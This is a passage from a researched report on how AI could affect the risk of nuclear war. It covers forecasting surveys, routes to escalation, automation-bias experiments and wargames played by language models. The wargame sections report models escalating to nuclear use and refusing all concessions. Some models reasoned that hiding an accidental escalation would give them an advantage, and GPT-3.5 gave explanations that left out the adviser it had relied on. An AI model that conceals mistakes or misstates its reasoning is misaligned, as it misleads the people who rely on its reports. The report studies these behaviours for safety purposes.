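| Accidental explosion, before 2030 | 1% (0.01–10%) | 0.05% (0.01–0.3%) | – |
| Deliberate explosion, before 2030 | 1% (0.1–10%) | 0.5% (0.1–2%) | – |

All three groups answered the same question about 10 million deaths, so different wording cannot explain the gaps between their estimates. The public's median estimate was twice the experts', and the experts' was five times that of the superforecasters, who had the best forecasting records. The public sample was not representative, because the institute had originally recruited the participants through Facebook advertisements aimed at people interested in subjects such as world news.

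Experts and superforecasters disagreed most about explosions caused by mistakes. The experts' median estimate was twice the superforecasters' for a deliberate explosion, but 13 times as high for an inadvertent one and 20 times as high for an accidental one. The experts may know more about how warning systems fail, or they may overestimate how often a near miss turns into a disaster because they spend their careers studying near misses.

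The answers about inadvertent explosions come closest to what Barrett and colleagues modelled. Spread over the years to 2030, the experts' 1.3 per cent is about 0.2 per cent a year, and the superforecasters' 0.1 per cent is about 0.02 per cent a year. The model's median was 0.9 per cent a year for the United States and Russia alone. The experts therefore gave a mistaken attack by any country a lower probability than the model's median for those two. The superforecasters' figure is near the bottom of the model's range.

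Most experts did not think that one mistaken attack would necessarily lead to mass death on the scale in the main question. After an inadvertent explosion, the median expert would triple their estimate of the chance of a catastrophe by 2045, from 5 per cent to about 15 per cent. An accidental explosion would leave the median estimate unchanged. Roughly 15 per cent of participants would lower their estimate after an accidental explosion, because they thought the shock might persuade governments to reduce the danger.

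The superforecasters' record does not settle who is right, because most of the evidence for their skill comes from questions about events one to six months ahead rather than two decades. However, they spent a median of about 13 hours on the surveys, compared with 7.5 for the experts. The experts came mostly from universities and think tanks, and very few came from eastern Europe, East Asia or the Middle East.

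Expert estimates have also varied with the question and the date. The study cites a 2005 survey of specialists in weapons proliferation and national security, whose median estimate was a 20 per cent chance of a nuclear attack within ten years. No attack happened, but this is weak evidence about the quality of the estimate, because a 20 per cent chance already meant that an attack was unlikely. In a much smaller survey from 1997, the median estimate of the chance that nuclear weapons would be used in combat by 2047 was 29 per cent among 11 experts and 30 per cent among 23 non-experts.

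### Estimates that involve AI

Participants in the 2024 study also considered a policy under which the United States, Russia, China, France and Britain would agree on a way to assess the risks of AI in nuclear command and control and temporarily stop using high-risk models in those systems. The median expert thought this would cut the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 20 per cent, and the median superforecaster thought 7 per cent. These are relative cuts, so 20 per cent off a 5 per cent risk would leave 4 per cent.

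If the policy worked only by making AI safer, an expert who expected it to cut the danger by 20 per cent must have attributed at least a fifth of that danger to AI in these systems. Some participants may also have counted the benefits of five rival governments working together. More than a fifth of the experts expected no effect. The median expert gave the policy a 20 per cent chance of adoption, and the median superforecaster gave it 9 per cent.

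A more recent survey, the AI Risk Barometer, asked people who work in national security about AI directly. The Institute for Security and Technology ran it from April to July 2026 with support from the Future of Life Institute. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports the answers of 111 people, 87 per cent of whom worked or had worked for the American government. The team found them through professional contacts and referrals, so the sample may contain too many people who already saw AI as an important risk.

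Respondents estimated the likelihood that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050. Twenty-six per cent chose a probability of at least 10 per cent, and most of the others chose lower figures. The 2024 study used the same 10 million threshold, perhaps because one researcher, Bridget Williams, worked on both surveys. But the questions cover different events. A nuclear war that leaders started deliberately and without AI would count only in the 2024 study, and a pandemic created with AI would count only in the Barometer.

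The Barometer's optional section on nuclear weapons addresses the fear of an error more directly, but respondents ranked risks rather than estimating how likely they were. Forty-two people answered it, mostly specialists in defence or weapons of mass destruction. Sixty-two per cent put wrong or ambiguous output from AI among their top three risks, and the same share chose automation bias under time pressure. In their written answers, respondents feared nuclear use by mistake more than a deliberate attack. One described "the launch of a nuclear weapon from errant data", a scenario very similar to one imagined by a participant in the British focus groups.

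Specialists and the public therefore agree that an error could lead to nuclear war, but their estimates of the chance of a nuclear catastrophe from any cause differ by a factor of about two. Neither study asked for the probability that an AI error would start a nuclear war, so they do not show whether the public overestimates that particular risk. Opinion polls do not show this either. The finding that 46 per cent of Americans call a nuclear war within ten years likely measures how many people hold that view, not the probability of war.

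A 2022 survey can be misread in the same way. In it, 36 per cent of researchers who worked on language software thought AI could cause a catastrophe as bad as nuclear war. The question used nuclear war as a measure of severity and did not cover whether AI might start one. The survey predates ChatGPT, so it is now mainly of historical interest.

### Whether such weak numbers are worth using

Critics can fairly object that all these probabilities rest on too little evidence to guide policy. No mistaken nuclear launch has occurred, the best alarm data are more than 40 years old, and forecasts of catastrophes can differ by several orders of magnitude. A precise figure may also make people overconfident. Baum and colleagues, who support this kind of modelling, thought that any number they produced at that stage would probably be quite wrong.

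The estimates are also less consistent than they seem. Barrett and colleagues compared their median of 0.9 per cent a year, which covered only mistaken launches, with an earlier estimate by the engineer Martin Hellman of about 1 per cent, which covered nuclear war from every cause. If both were right, deliberate nuclear war would add almost nothing to the danger. Barrett and colleagues also took the frequency of crises from Hellman, so the two estimates were not independent.

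One reply is that people who avoid numbers are still guessing. According to the 2024 study, American military chiefs gave the 1961 Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba a 30 per cent chance of success but described it to President Kennedy as "a fair chance", which he reportedly took to mean that the odds were good. In a 2018 survey, people's interpretations of "a real possibility" ranged from 20 to 80 per cent. A government that calls an accidental nuclear war "very unlikely" has also made an estimate, but nobody can tell what it is or check it later.

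People can also use numerical estimates to compare the risk they expect with the risk they would accept. In the Barometer, 56 people gave definite answers about both the chance of an AI catastrophe and the highest chance they thought society should accept. Of these, 45 per cent put the expected chance above the acceptable one, and another 16 per cent put both in the same range. Of all those who answered the question about acceptable risk, 24 per cent said they were too uncertain to name a limit.

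In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, Hellman gives a different reason to build models: tracing the steps to a disaster can reveal routes that people would otherwise miss. Hellman accepts that methods from nuclear power and spaceflight are hard to apply to nuclear deterrence and need much more research. The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory study that includes this work treats such models as one of four complementary approaches, alongside historical cases, expert judgement and the theory of complex systems.

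The models are more useful for comparing policies than for stating the overall risk. Barrett and colleagues give less weight to particular values than to ranges and trends. In their main model, the median annual risk fell from 0.9 to 0.5 per cent if either the United States or Russia credibly kept its missile submarines far from the other's coast, and to 0.3 per cent if both did. Missiles would then take longer to arrive, leaving more time to identify a false alarm. Keeping submarines away also reduced the risk when they assumed that leaders would ignore alarms outside a crisis, so the benefit does not depend on the disputed assumption that leaders would act on them.

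A comparison can still be wrong if people change their behaviour in ways the model leaves out. Barrett and colleagues note that if one country believed the other's submarines were far away, the other could exploit that belief to launch a surprise attack at close range. Similarly, a president who comes to trust warning software more may act on an alarm they would once have questioned. To estimate the software's effect on the risk of war, researchers would therefore have to count its false alarms and also test how officers and leaders respond to the alarms it still raises.

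## How an error could become a war

An error in military software can lead to the use of force without starting a war, because the other side may choose not to retaliate, as Pakistan did after the Indian missile accident of 2022. Analysts of escalation study why a government might retaliate instead, and why the exchange might then continue. They also warn that AI could make nuclear war more likely even when it works as intended, a danger the focus groups did not mention.

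### Less time to decide

According to AI Frontiers, boost-glide weapons cut the time to check a nuclear warning and decide how to respond from the usual 15 to 30 minutes to less than ten. A rocket carries the weapon to a great height, from which it glides towards its target, manoeuvring around sensors and defences.

Much of the lost time is time leaders would have used to check the warning. Satellites should still detect the rocket's exhaust almost at once, but ground radars, the second source of evidence, would detect a glider later than a ballistic missile because it flies lower and stays below their horizon for longer. Leaders would know that something had been launched but have less time to find out where it was going. This delay is mainly due to the low flight path and would exist without AI.

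AI can add to the pressure by speeding up analysis. Suppose a country's planners once needed a day to prepare a list of targets and now need ten minutes. When its rival sees unexplained activity at an airbase, it can no longer assume it has a day to telephone and ask. The rival may feel obliged to act on its first interpretation, even if its own software has made no mistake.

First interpretations are often bad. AI Frontiers notes that Kennedy's advisers considered many of the most dangerous American options early in the Cuban missile crisis and later dropped them. They had almost two weeks, whereas neighbours such as India and Pakistan would have only minutes to react after a launch, even with old missiles, because they are so close.

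### Systems that react to each other

On 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by 5 to 6 per cent within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. According to the regulators who investigated this "flash crash", an investment fund had set a program to sell futures contracts worth $4.1 billion at a pace tied to the volume of trading, whatever the price. High-speed trading programs bought many of the contracts and resold them to one another. This raised the volume, so the fund's program sold faster. Together, the programs caused the fall, although each followed its instructions.

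Some analysts fear a "flash war" between armed systems that respond to each other automatically. Suppose country A's ships answer any attack with 1.5 times the force they received, while country B's drones answer with 0.8 times. Each round of replies multiplies the force by 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2, so after ten rounds it is about six times as great. If B's drones answered with 0.6 times the force, the multiplier would be 0.9 and the fighting would die down. A's engineers could not learn which would happen by testing only their own software, because the result also depends on B's.

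Rivals have good reason to keep their military AI software secret. AI Frontiers therefore predicts that opposing systems will first interact in a real confrontation, and that miscalculation will then be almost certain. A false detection or a real warning shot could start the exchange.

A flash war would in one respect be harder to stop than the flash crash, because no neutral body like an exchange could pause the fighting. In the crash, an automatic five-second pause in futures trading helped to end the fall in prices. The exchanges later cancelled trades made at absurd prices, but deaths in a war could not be reversed.

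In other respects, war is much slower than trading. Ships run out of missiles, aircraft must return to base and armies take days to move. A nuclear launch also requires a leader's order in the American and Russian systems. Automated weapons could plausibly fight a short battle before any officer understood what was happening, but people would probably then decide whether to continue. The greater danger is that they would decide after losing a ship and its crew, with each government convinced the other had fired first.

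### When an attack on one force looks like an attack on another

Analysts use the term "entanglement" for the sharing of systems between conventional and nuclear forces. SIPRI's examples include American early warning satellites, which detect both conventional and nuclear attacks and can trigger missile defences, and Russia's Iskander launchers, whose short-range missiles can carry either type of warhead. SIPRI also cites a 2018 article in which the nuclear policy analyst James Acton argued that the vulnerability of command and control systems made an inadvertent nuclear war more likely.

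Suppose the United States and China are fighting a conventional war, and an American satellite is helping to shoot down Chinese missiles. China disables the satellite so that more of its missiles will get through. The satellite is also part of the system that warns the United States of a nuclear attack, and officers in Washington would expect to lose it just before such an attack. Both sides have their facts right, but the Americans misread why China disabled the satellite.

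An AI error could have the same result. Targeting software might classify a ground station as an ordinary communications site because its records left out the station's nuclear role, much as outdated American records still listed the school at Minab as a military site. The strike would hit the intended building, and the country that lost it might conclude that a nuclear attack was coming.

Submarines create a similar problem. *Undersea nuclear forces* (Stefanick, 2025) explains that China and Russia keep their missile submarines in protected waters near home, where their attack submarines and other ships also operate. An American crew hunting a Chinese attack submarine could therefore threaten China's nuclear missiles without meaning to. Better identification software might help the crew avoid this, but only if American commanders were willing to leave the missile submarines alone.

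Spying can also look like preparation for an attack. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, the security analysts Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani point out that a cyberattack on a nuclear command network would probably require lasting access to it. A country that discovered such an intrusion could not easily tell whether the intruder wanted to read its messages or block a launch order.

Ukraine's attack on Russian airfields with 117 drones in June 2025 partly tested these ideas. *Addressing Multidomain Nuclear Escalation Risk* (Wan, 2026) reports that the attack disabled an estimated 10 to 13 nuclear-capable bombers. Ukraine was apparently targeting the long-range aircraft that had been launching cruise missiles at it. Some Russian military bloggers called for a nuclear response, but officials did not.

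Russia's restraint is encouraging, but it had little reason to fear for its nuclear forces as a whole. It still had missiles in silos, on trucks and in submarines, and Ukraine had no nuclear weapons to follow up with. Russia might have reacted differently if it had believed that the United States had helped. Wan notes that the attack left open whether it had, though Ukraine reportedly gave Washington no notice. Seven months before the attack, Russia had revised its nuclear doctrine to cover aggression by a non-nuclear state backed by a nuclear one.

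### Precautions that look like preparations

A government that believes a false warning may take precautions without firing anything, as American bomber crews did in June 1980. It might send submarines to sea or drive truck-mounted missiles out of their garrisons. A government planning to attack would take the same precautions, because it would expect retaliation.

A rival's decision to disperse its missiles is stronger evidence of a coming attack if peaceful states rarely do the same. Suppose there is one chance in a thousand that a rival is about to attack, and that a state about to attack would always disperse its missiles first. If a peaceful but frightened state would disperse them half the time, the chance of an attack after a dispersal is, by Bayes' rule, 0.2 per cent. If a peaceful state would do so only one time in a hundred, the chance is 9 per cent.

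AI could make this mistake worse. A system trained on years of calm would have learned that missiles seldom leave their garrisons, so in a crisis it might still use the figure of one in a hundred when the right figure was closer to a half. It would report the movements correctly but greatly overstate what they meant. SIPRI similarly says that predictive software may be good at calculating where a missile will land, because physics determines the answer, but bad at inferring intentions from actions.

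The second state may then disperse its own missiles in alarm, and the first may take this as proof that the original warning was right. In *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?*, a paper from the American research organisation RAND, Geist and Lohn (2018) note that inadvertent escalation becomes much more likely when states move nuclear forces during a crisis to send a signal.

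Fabricated evidence can make the other side's intentions still harder to judge, even when the software that produces it works properly. In May 2025, mainstream broadcasters in India and Pakistan showed AI-generated material about successful strikes and captured territory. Wan warns that better fakes could mislead the two governments in a future crisis.

### AI that finds hidden missiles

Nuclear deterrence depends on the threat of retaliation. A country has a second-strike capability if enough of its weapons would survive a nuclear attack to do terrible damage in return. To help them survive, countries hide some missiles on submarines in the ocean and move others around on trucks or trains. A leader with this capability can wait until after an attack to respond, instead of launching as soon as a warning arrives.

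AI could weaken deterrence by helping an enemy find a country's nuclear forces. Geist and Lohn drew on three workshops that RAND held in May and June 2017, where specialists in AI and nuclear security considered the period up to 2040. They mainly concluded that a tracking system "needs only to be perceived as capable to be destabilizing". They add that a system that almost works might be more dangerous than one that does, because neither side would know how far to trust it.

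In RAND's model of an attack on mobile missile launchers, finding a target is only part of the problem, because the launcher can move before a weapon arrives. A truck driving at 30 kilometres an hour for ten minutes could end up anywhere within five kilometres of where a satellite last detected it, an area of about 79 square kilometres. After five minutes, the area is only about 20 square kilometres. In the model, covering the area one launcher could have reached took three large warheads from submarine missiles with a ten-minute flight time, but only one or two from cruise missiles fired nearby. From very close range, even conventional weapons might be enough.

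An attacker would therefore want weapons close to the launchers, and its chance to strike might last only minutes. A country that saw such weapons gathering on its borders could conclude that it must use its missiles or lose them. Geist and Lohn suggest that rivals could agree to keep such weapons a certain distance away, which each side could verify.

This makes a false alarm more dangerous, as a small calculation shows. Let *M* be the loss from launching when there is no attack, and *W* the extra loss from waiting when the attack is real. A leader who wants to minimize the expected loss should launch only if the probability of an attack is above *M*/(*M* + *W*). The figures below set *M* at 100.

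| Expected effect of an attack on the country's nuclear forces | Extra loss from waiting (*W*) | Certainty needed before launching |
|---|---|---|
| Most would survive | 5 | 95% |
| Many would be lost | 25 | 80% |
| Nearly all would be lost | 100 | 50% |

In an earlier example, a warning during a crisis was 91 per cent likely to be true. Given that warning, the leader in the top row would wait, and the leaders in the other two would launch. All three have the same warning system and differ only in how easily the enemy can find their missiles, so accurate AI in one country can make a false alarm more dangerous in another. The figures are invented. A leader who thought retaliation would save nobody could set *W* at zero and never launch on warning.

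### Whether anyone could find them all

Most recent research suggests that AI will not soon enable a successful disarming strike against a major power. In *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, Sanchez (2026) examined technologies that might reveal submarines and concluded that only using AI to process passive sonar, which listens without emitting sound, could improve detection, and only gradually. Sanchez thinks a threat to missile submarines in the coming decades is highly unlikely. Stefanick expects these submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years, partly because it is easier to place sensors in one's own waters to protect submarines than in distant seas to hunt them.

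Land-based missiles are simpler to protect. MacDonald, in *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space*, finds that crews can easily keep mobile launchers survivable today by changing how they operate. Lalwani mentions hanging nets over roads and building decoys, which cost far less than the satellites they would counter.

An attacker also has to find nearly everything at once. If it had a 95 per cent chance of destroying each target, and the chances were independent, it would have a 60 per cent chance of destroying all of 10 targets but only a 0.6 per cent chance of destroying all of 100. According to Winter-Levy, one missile submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads, so failing to destroy even one submarine could be catastrophic. The attacker could not rehearse the whole operation against real submarines either. *The end of MAD?* (Glaser, 2025), which introduces a set of articles on the subject,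 describes America's prospects of limiting the damage from retaliation as "poor and declining".

Others expect faster change. AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* argues that AI-assisted research could make a disarming strike feasible by the mid-2030s. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, two former American officials disagree about how long submarines can stay hidden. Chris McGuire doubts that a vessel hundreds of feet long can evade future sensors and would not count on it even for the next five to ten years. Pranay Vaddi does not think submarines are close to becoming detectable, but says that even a 10 per cent increase in the risk to them might alter how the United States deploys its nuclear forces.

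The sceptics have the better case for the next decade. AI has advanced quickly in fields such as mathematics, where it can work without new equipment, but an ocean-wide search would need huge numbers of sensors, and software cannot detect sounds that the sensors did not pick up. The sceptics' case is weaker for countries with few weapons. SIPRI expects large, varied arsenals to remain fairly secure, while smaller ones, such as those of India, Pakistan and North Korea, may become more vulnerable.

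Governments can also act on the fear of such a capability long before anyone has it. SIPRI thinks that worries about American conventional weapons are probably one reason for China's nuclear build-up. Geist and Lohn describe how Russia, which once planned to rely on mobile missiles, began to invest again in large missiles in fixed silos, which makes launching on warning more attractive. SIPRI estimates that 2,100 to 2,200 warheads are already on high alert worldwide, nearly all of them Russian or American, according to Brussels Signal's *States increasingly rely on nuclear weapons as instruments of national power* (2026). If China decided that it also had to launch on warning, a false alarm in a third country could lead to nuclear war.

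### The case that AI will not start a nuclear war

AI Frontiers argues that fear of AI launching nuclear weapons distracts from more realistic dangers, partly because armed forces have little use for AI in nuclear decisions. They need it to find small, moving targets in conventional war, whereas nuclear planners choose large targets in advance. A study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from China's armed forces found none for nuclear decision-making. Published requests would not include secret projects, but the result fits what is known of Chinese leaders' desire for tighter personal control over their forces.

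Soviet history also suggests that even a government that fears a surprise attack on its leaders can be unwilling to let a machine decide whether to retaliate. According to Geist and Lohn, the Soviet Union considered a system that would launch missiles by itself if it lost contact with the country's leaders, but apparently chose a version that kept a human in the loop.

This is good evidence that no leader will hand the first launch decision to AI, but a person could still give the order in every route to war described above. AI Frontiers accepts this and argues that AI makes humans more likely to start a nuclear war. Leaders could also delegate lower-level decisions to AI. Vaddi imagines a future president approving a general plan, after which autonomous weapons attack individual targets without separate approval.

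Vaddi also argues that leaders of every kind have been very reluctant to use nuclear weapons. That reluctance protects well against a single unexpected alarm, because a leader who does not want to launch will look for reasons to doubt it. It protects less well when satellites or submarines really have been attacked and leaders are unsure only of what the attack means. It is weakest when leaders think they will lose their ability to retaliate if they wait, because holding back then seems dangerous too.

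Like Sarah Mineiro, Vaddi hopes AI will give leaders more time, which is a reasonable hope when the danger is a false alarm. Geist and Lohn think more reliable warning systems could make accidental escalation less likely. Software might also warn planners that a bunker on their target list serves nuclear forces. But with five more minutes, leaders would still not know why a rival had dispersed its missiles, and vulnerable missiles would be no safer. Geist and Lohn add that a government confident that it can predict escalation might take risks it would avoid if it were unsure.

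The 2026 war with Iran offers only limited support for the optimists, because Iran had no nuclear weapons to fear losing and so the war could not test the most dangerous of these mechanisms. American forces, helped by AI, struck more than 10,000 targets in the first four weeks, and AI Frontiers points out that nobody has linked this to the feared nuclear scenarios.

### Which routes depend most on machine error

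The table lists the routes to war from the most to the least dependent on a machine error. Shorter decision times make every route harder to stop, but they are not a separate route because they don't start a conflict on their own.

| Route to war | Role of machine error | What more accurate AI would change |
|---|---|---|
| A leader launches on a false alarm from warning software | Essential | There would be fewer false alarms, but leaders might trust each one more |
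| Automated weapons react to each other | Often the trigger, but every later reply can follow the rules | Fewer exchanges would start by mistake, but they could still grow |
| One side reads the other's precautions as preparation for an attack | A possible trigger, as are an exercise and a real scare | Governments would see movements more clearly, but not the reasons for them |
| A conventional attack damages nuclear forces or their warning systems | Unnecessary, because the attacker may hit exactly what it aimed at | Planners could avoid nuclear sites more easily, or attack them more easily |
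| A country fears that its hidden weapons are no longer safe | None | The fear would grow |

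## Experiments and wargames on crisis decisions

In most scenarios where an AI error leads to war, someone has to make a decision. Researchers cannot watch people make these decisions in a real nuclear crisis, so they present imaginary crises to volunteers, politicians and, increasingly, language models.

### Believing a machine that is wrong

For an undergraduate thesis, a student put 113 people in a position like that of Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who doubted a satellite warning in 1983. The participants worked through five imaginary crises between the United States and North Korea. In each, they saw 25 warning indicators and had one minute and 45 seconds to estimate the chance of a North Korean nuclear launch and decide whether to strike first.

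The first four crises were practice, and participants learned after each one whether North Korea had launched. One group saw only the indicators. The others also read an assessment that they thought came from a language model trained on military data, although the student controlled its contents. In the fifth crisis, the indicators did not suggest a high risk, but the assessment put the chance of a launch at 67 per cent and recommended a pre-emptive strike.

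| Group | Launched in the fifth crisis | People |
|---|---|---|
| No AI adviser | 8.8% | 3 of 34 |
| AI adviser that had been reliable in practice | 31.4% | 11 of 35 |
| AI adviser that had made one glaring mistake in practice | 9.1% | 4 of 44 |

The head counts can be worked out from the percentages and the total of 113, because only one set of group sizes fits both. The increase from 8.8 to 31.4 per cent was statistically significant, but it was a difference of about eight people.

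Those who launched had weak grounds for trusting the adviser. Coin tosses would predict four crises in a row correctly one time in 16, and even the adviser's own estimate left a one in three chance that no attack was coming. Officers who had used a warning system for ten years without a false alarm would have a much better reason to trust it, and might find it harder to doubt. But they would also know that millions of lives were at stake, which could make them check more carefully than people filling in a questionnaire.

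The experiment had no group that received the same advice from a human, so participants may have been deferring to any confident adviser, not just a machine. About two-thirds said they had no significant relevant expertise. Participants also faced a different choice from Petrov, who had to decide whether to report an alarm as genuine, not whether to start a war.

The most useful result is that a single mistake by the AI during practice returned the launch rate to its level without AI. Armed forces could copy this by including exercises in which the software is badly wrong. But the participants had seen the mistake shortly before the test, so nobody knows how long their caution would last. The fifth crisis also involved only a false warning, and people who have learned to distrust a system may ignore a real warning.

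Knowing more about AI might also protect people from trusting it too much. Horowitz and Kahn tested this in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023) with 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Britain. Participants had to identify aircraft as their own country's or an enemy's. After five practice rounds, they saw ten aircraft with partly or completely hidden markings and had seven or ten seconds to identify each one. In most rounds, they then received advice, randomly right or wrong, from a human analyst or an AI system and could change their answer.

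People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answer about 20 per cent of the time when AI advised them. The figure was 25 per cent among people with a moderate background and 16 per cent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think that people who know a little about AI overestimate how well they understand it. The pattern is plausible, but the differences are small, and few respondents were near the top of the scale. Only 25 answered both of the study's knowledge questions completely correctly.

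Changing an answer is not always a sign of automation bias. Participants averaged 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds, hardly better than guessing, which gave many of them good reason to take advice. A better measure is the share of changes that corrected a mistake instead of introducing one. Among people who had done badly in practice, this share rose with their background in AI, from about 50 per cent to nearly 70 per cent.

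Horowitz and Kahn also found that people followed human advisers more often than AI when told the advisers were thoroughly tested and trained, but followed AI more often when told the advisers were still in training. If soldiers react the same way, they may rely too readily on software that is not ready for service.

Adding a second AI to check the first might not help. The thesis also tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both now long out of date, on the same five crises, ten times for each version. With no adviser, neither model launched in the fifth crisis. With a reliable one, GPT-3.5 launched nine times out of ten and GPT-4 four times. In five of its nine launches, GPT-3.5 gave reasons that did not mention the adviser and described the warning data as alarming. An officer who read such an explanation would think two systems had independently found evidence of an attack.

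### Handing over the launch decision on purpose

Governments normally want to avoid a launch that no person has approved, but Schwartz and Horowitz examined one reason a government might accept that danger, or even advertise it. A nuclear threat against a country that can retaliate is hard to believe, because carrying it out could destroy both sides. In the game of chicken, two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. If one driver throws the steering wheel out of the window, only the other can swerve to prevent a crash.

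Handing the launch decision to a computer works in much the same way. The computer will not pause before retaliating unless someone has programmed it to, so a leader who switches it on gives up the chance to back down. Political scientists call this tying one's hands. Delegating the decision to a junior officer, as the Soviet Perimeter system could, commits the leader less firmly because the officer might refuse.

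The researchers tested the idea with a story set in 2030, in which Russia has invaded Estonia. President Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain or another European country if NATO uses missiles or aircraft against his troops. People control the launch in one version, while in the other an AI system will launch automatically if Russian sensors detect a NATO attack. Intelligence agencies confirm that Putin has given the order and, in the second version, that the system is on.

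| Effect of automating the threat | 800 members of the public, September 2023 | About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024 | 117 members of Parliament, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected chance of Russian nuclear use if NATO intervened | 12 points higher | Higher | No difference (about 39% in both versions) |
| Willingness to back down | Higher | No significant difference | 9 points higher |
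| Expected chance of a nuclear accident if NATO did not intervene | 13 points higher | Higher | No significant difference |

In the first study, the researchers told participants that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. They removed that sentence from the later studies because a real system might have an override. The milder wording may explain why the second study found no significant effect on willingness to back down. The parliamentarians read both versions of the story in random order, whereas members of the public read only one, so the columns are not strictly comparable.

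Automation made the parliamentarians more willing to give way, even though they thought it no more likely that Russia would carry out the threat. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest two explanations, which the experiment did not test: the politicians may have been less sure of their estimates when nobody could bargain with the machine, or they may have thought voters would forgive them for giving in to something so unusual.

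Members of the public thought a mistaken launch more likely when a machine was in charge. Schwartz and Horowitz argue that this fear could encourage a country to give in, which would benefit the government using the machine. But giving in would protect NATO only if Russia then switched the system off, since an accident could otherwise still happen. In the first study, automation raised the expected danger by about the same amount whether or not NATO intervened. If respondents backed down to avoid an accident, they must have expected the crisis, and the machine's role in it, to end once NATO gave in.

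The politicians, by contrast, did not see a significantly higher risk of accidents, though a sample of 117 could easily miss a modest difference. They may have assumed that any country would test such a system thoroughly before using it. If so, the people closest to real decisions could be less worried than the public about a machine's mistakes.

A real government would have trouble making the threat believable. In a later essay, *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) point out that no state would show a rival its source code, and that a state might claim to have automated its weapons when it had not. They also call the effects "meaningful but modest". In the first study, between 42 and 47 per cent of the public still supported crossing Putin's line. Most leaders would hate to give up control of their nuclear weapons, but one who was losing a war, or who expected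 an enemy's first strike to kill the country's leadership, might be more tempted.

In a wargame about a conflict in East Asia, which RAND published in 2020, human players sent a similar message of resolve by switching their conventional forces to more autonomous settings. The speed of those forces then led to escalation that the players had not intended. One game cannot show how often this would happen, but it does show that the same decision can both signal resolve and create a technical risk.

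### Language models as national leaders

Since 2024, researchers have also run crisis games with language models in place of people. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) describes an early study by Rivera and colleagues in which models led invented nations. Most of the models escalated, sometimes suddenly and without a clear pattern, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The models included early versions of ChatGPT and Claude, according to Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026).

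In the second, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China that offered no nuclear options. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their choices changed with the details of the scenario. The study is valuable because most later studies lack a human comparison, but the models it tested are now outdated.

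Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, ran 21 games between GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each model led an imaginary nuclear power in a dispute loosely based on the early Cold War. Every turn, both players announced an intended action and then secretly chose their real one. They had 30 options, from complete surrender through sanctions and conventional attacks to nuclear war. The side that escalated further gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game.

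Payne counts a nuclear strike on a military target, or anything higher on the list, as tactical nuclear use. At least one player reached that level in 20 of the 21 games. The table shows the share of each model's appearances in which it reached a given level.

| Model | Tactical nuclear use or higher | Threat to destroy cities or higher | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
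| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The 95 per cent figure is higher than any single model's because it counts every game in which either player reached the level of a tactical nuclear strike or above. Two of the options above a tactical strike are only threats, so a game could count without anyone attacking with a nuclear weapon. Both sides also made nuclear threats or preparations in 95 per cent of games, and this second figure is in the headline of King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026).

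No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions, even when it was losing badly. Opponents reduced their level of escalation after only 25 per cent of nuclear moves, and after 18 per cent of those at the tactical level or above. Axios gives the 25 per cent figure as the response to nuclear weapons use, but the figure also covers threats and alerts.

### Deadlines and built-in accidents

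GPT-5.2 reached the tactical level in one of its six appearances in games without a deadline, and in all eight of its appearances in games that ended after 12 to 20 turns. Its reasoning in one final turn was that nuclear use was extremely dangerous but that the alternative was certain defeat.

The deadline may not fully explain the aggression, because the scenarios with deadlines were also more frightening. One included the line "the side that hesitates faces total annihilation", and another included a warning that defeat would mean prison or execution for the country's leaders. Payne accepts that the design cannot fully separate the effect of the time limit from that of the story. Still, a model that seemed restrained in one test became aggressive in another, much as Paul Scharre feared could happen with systems that perform well in peacetime.

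The scenario about hesitation is the closest to a false alarm. Players read that the enemy was preparing a massive nuclear strike and might launch within hours. In one game, Gemini chose all-out nuclear war by the fourth turn, writing that time to act first was running out. In another, Claude wrote that its intelligence reports were only moderately reliable and that acting on a mistake could cause the war it wanted to prevent. It began by returning its forces to their pre-crisis positions.

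Payne also built accidents into the game. Whenever a player made a nuclear move, there was a 5 to 15 per cent chance that the program would replace it with one that was one to three steps more severe. Only that player was told that the change was an accident. It could tell its opponent, but some models reasoned that keeping quiet would give them an advantage. After one accident, GPT-5.2 reasoned that its opponent might now think it willing to escalate unpredictably. If advisers told leaders to keep quiet after a real accident, the leaders could lose their best chance of stopping further escalation, which is to explain the mistake quickly and honestly.

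These accidents also distort the results because they could make a move more severe but never milder. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, raises this objection. Accidents happened 46 times, in 86 per cent of the games. They caused two of the three cases of all-out nuclear war, including both of GPT-5.2's. The model had chosen a final warning in one case and several tactical strikes in the other.

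The fact that most of the all-out wars began by mistake does not by itself confirm the public's fear, because the frequency of accidents was an assumption of the game. With a 10 per cent chance of an accident on each nuclear move, ten such moves have a 65 per cent chance of producing at least one. The game also ended at once in both cases, so the opponent could not ask whether the attack was a mistake or hold back from retaliating.

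### Why another test gives much lower figures

Jensen and colleagues asked eight American and Chinese models for advice on single decisions instead of having them play whole games. Experts wrote 76 crisis scenarios with five possible answers: no escalation, threatening conventional force, using it, threatening nuclear force, and using it. The models gave about 380,000 answers across these and the study's other scenarios, which covered subjects such as arms control. In the crisis scenarios, Baidu's ERNIE chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons least often, in 8 per cent of its answers, and Zhipu's GLM most often, in 23 per cent.

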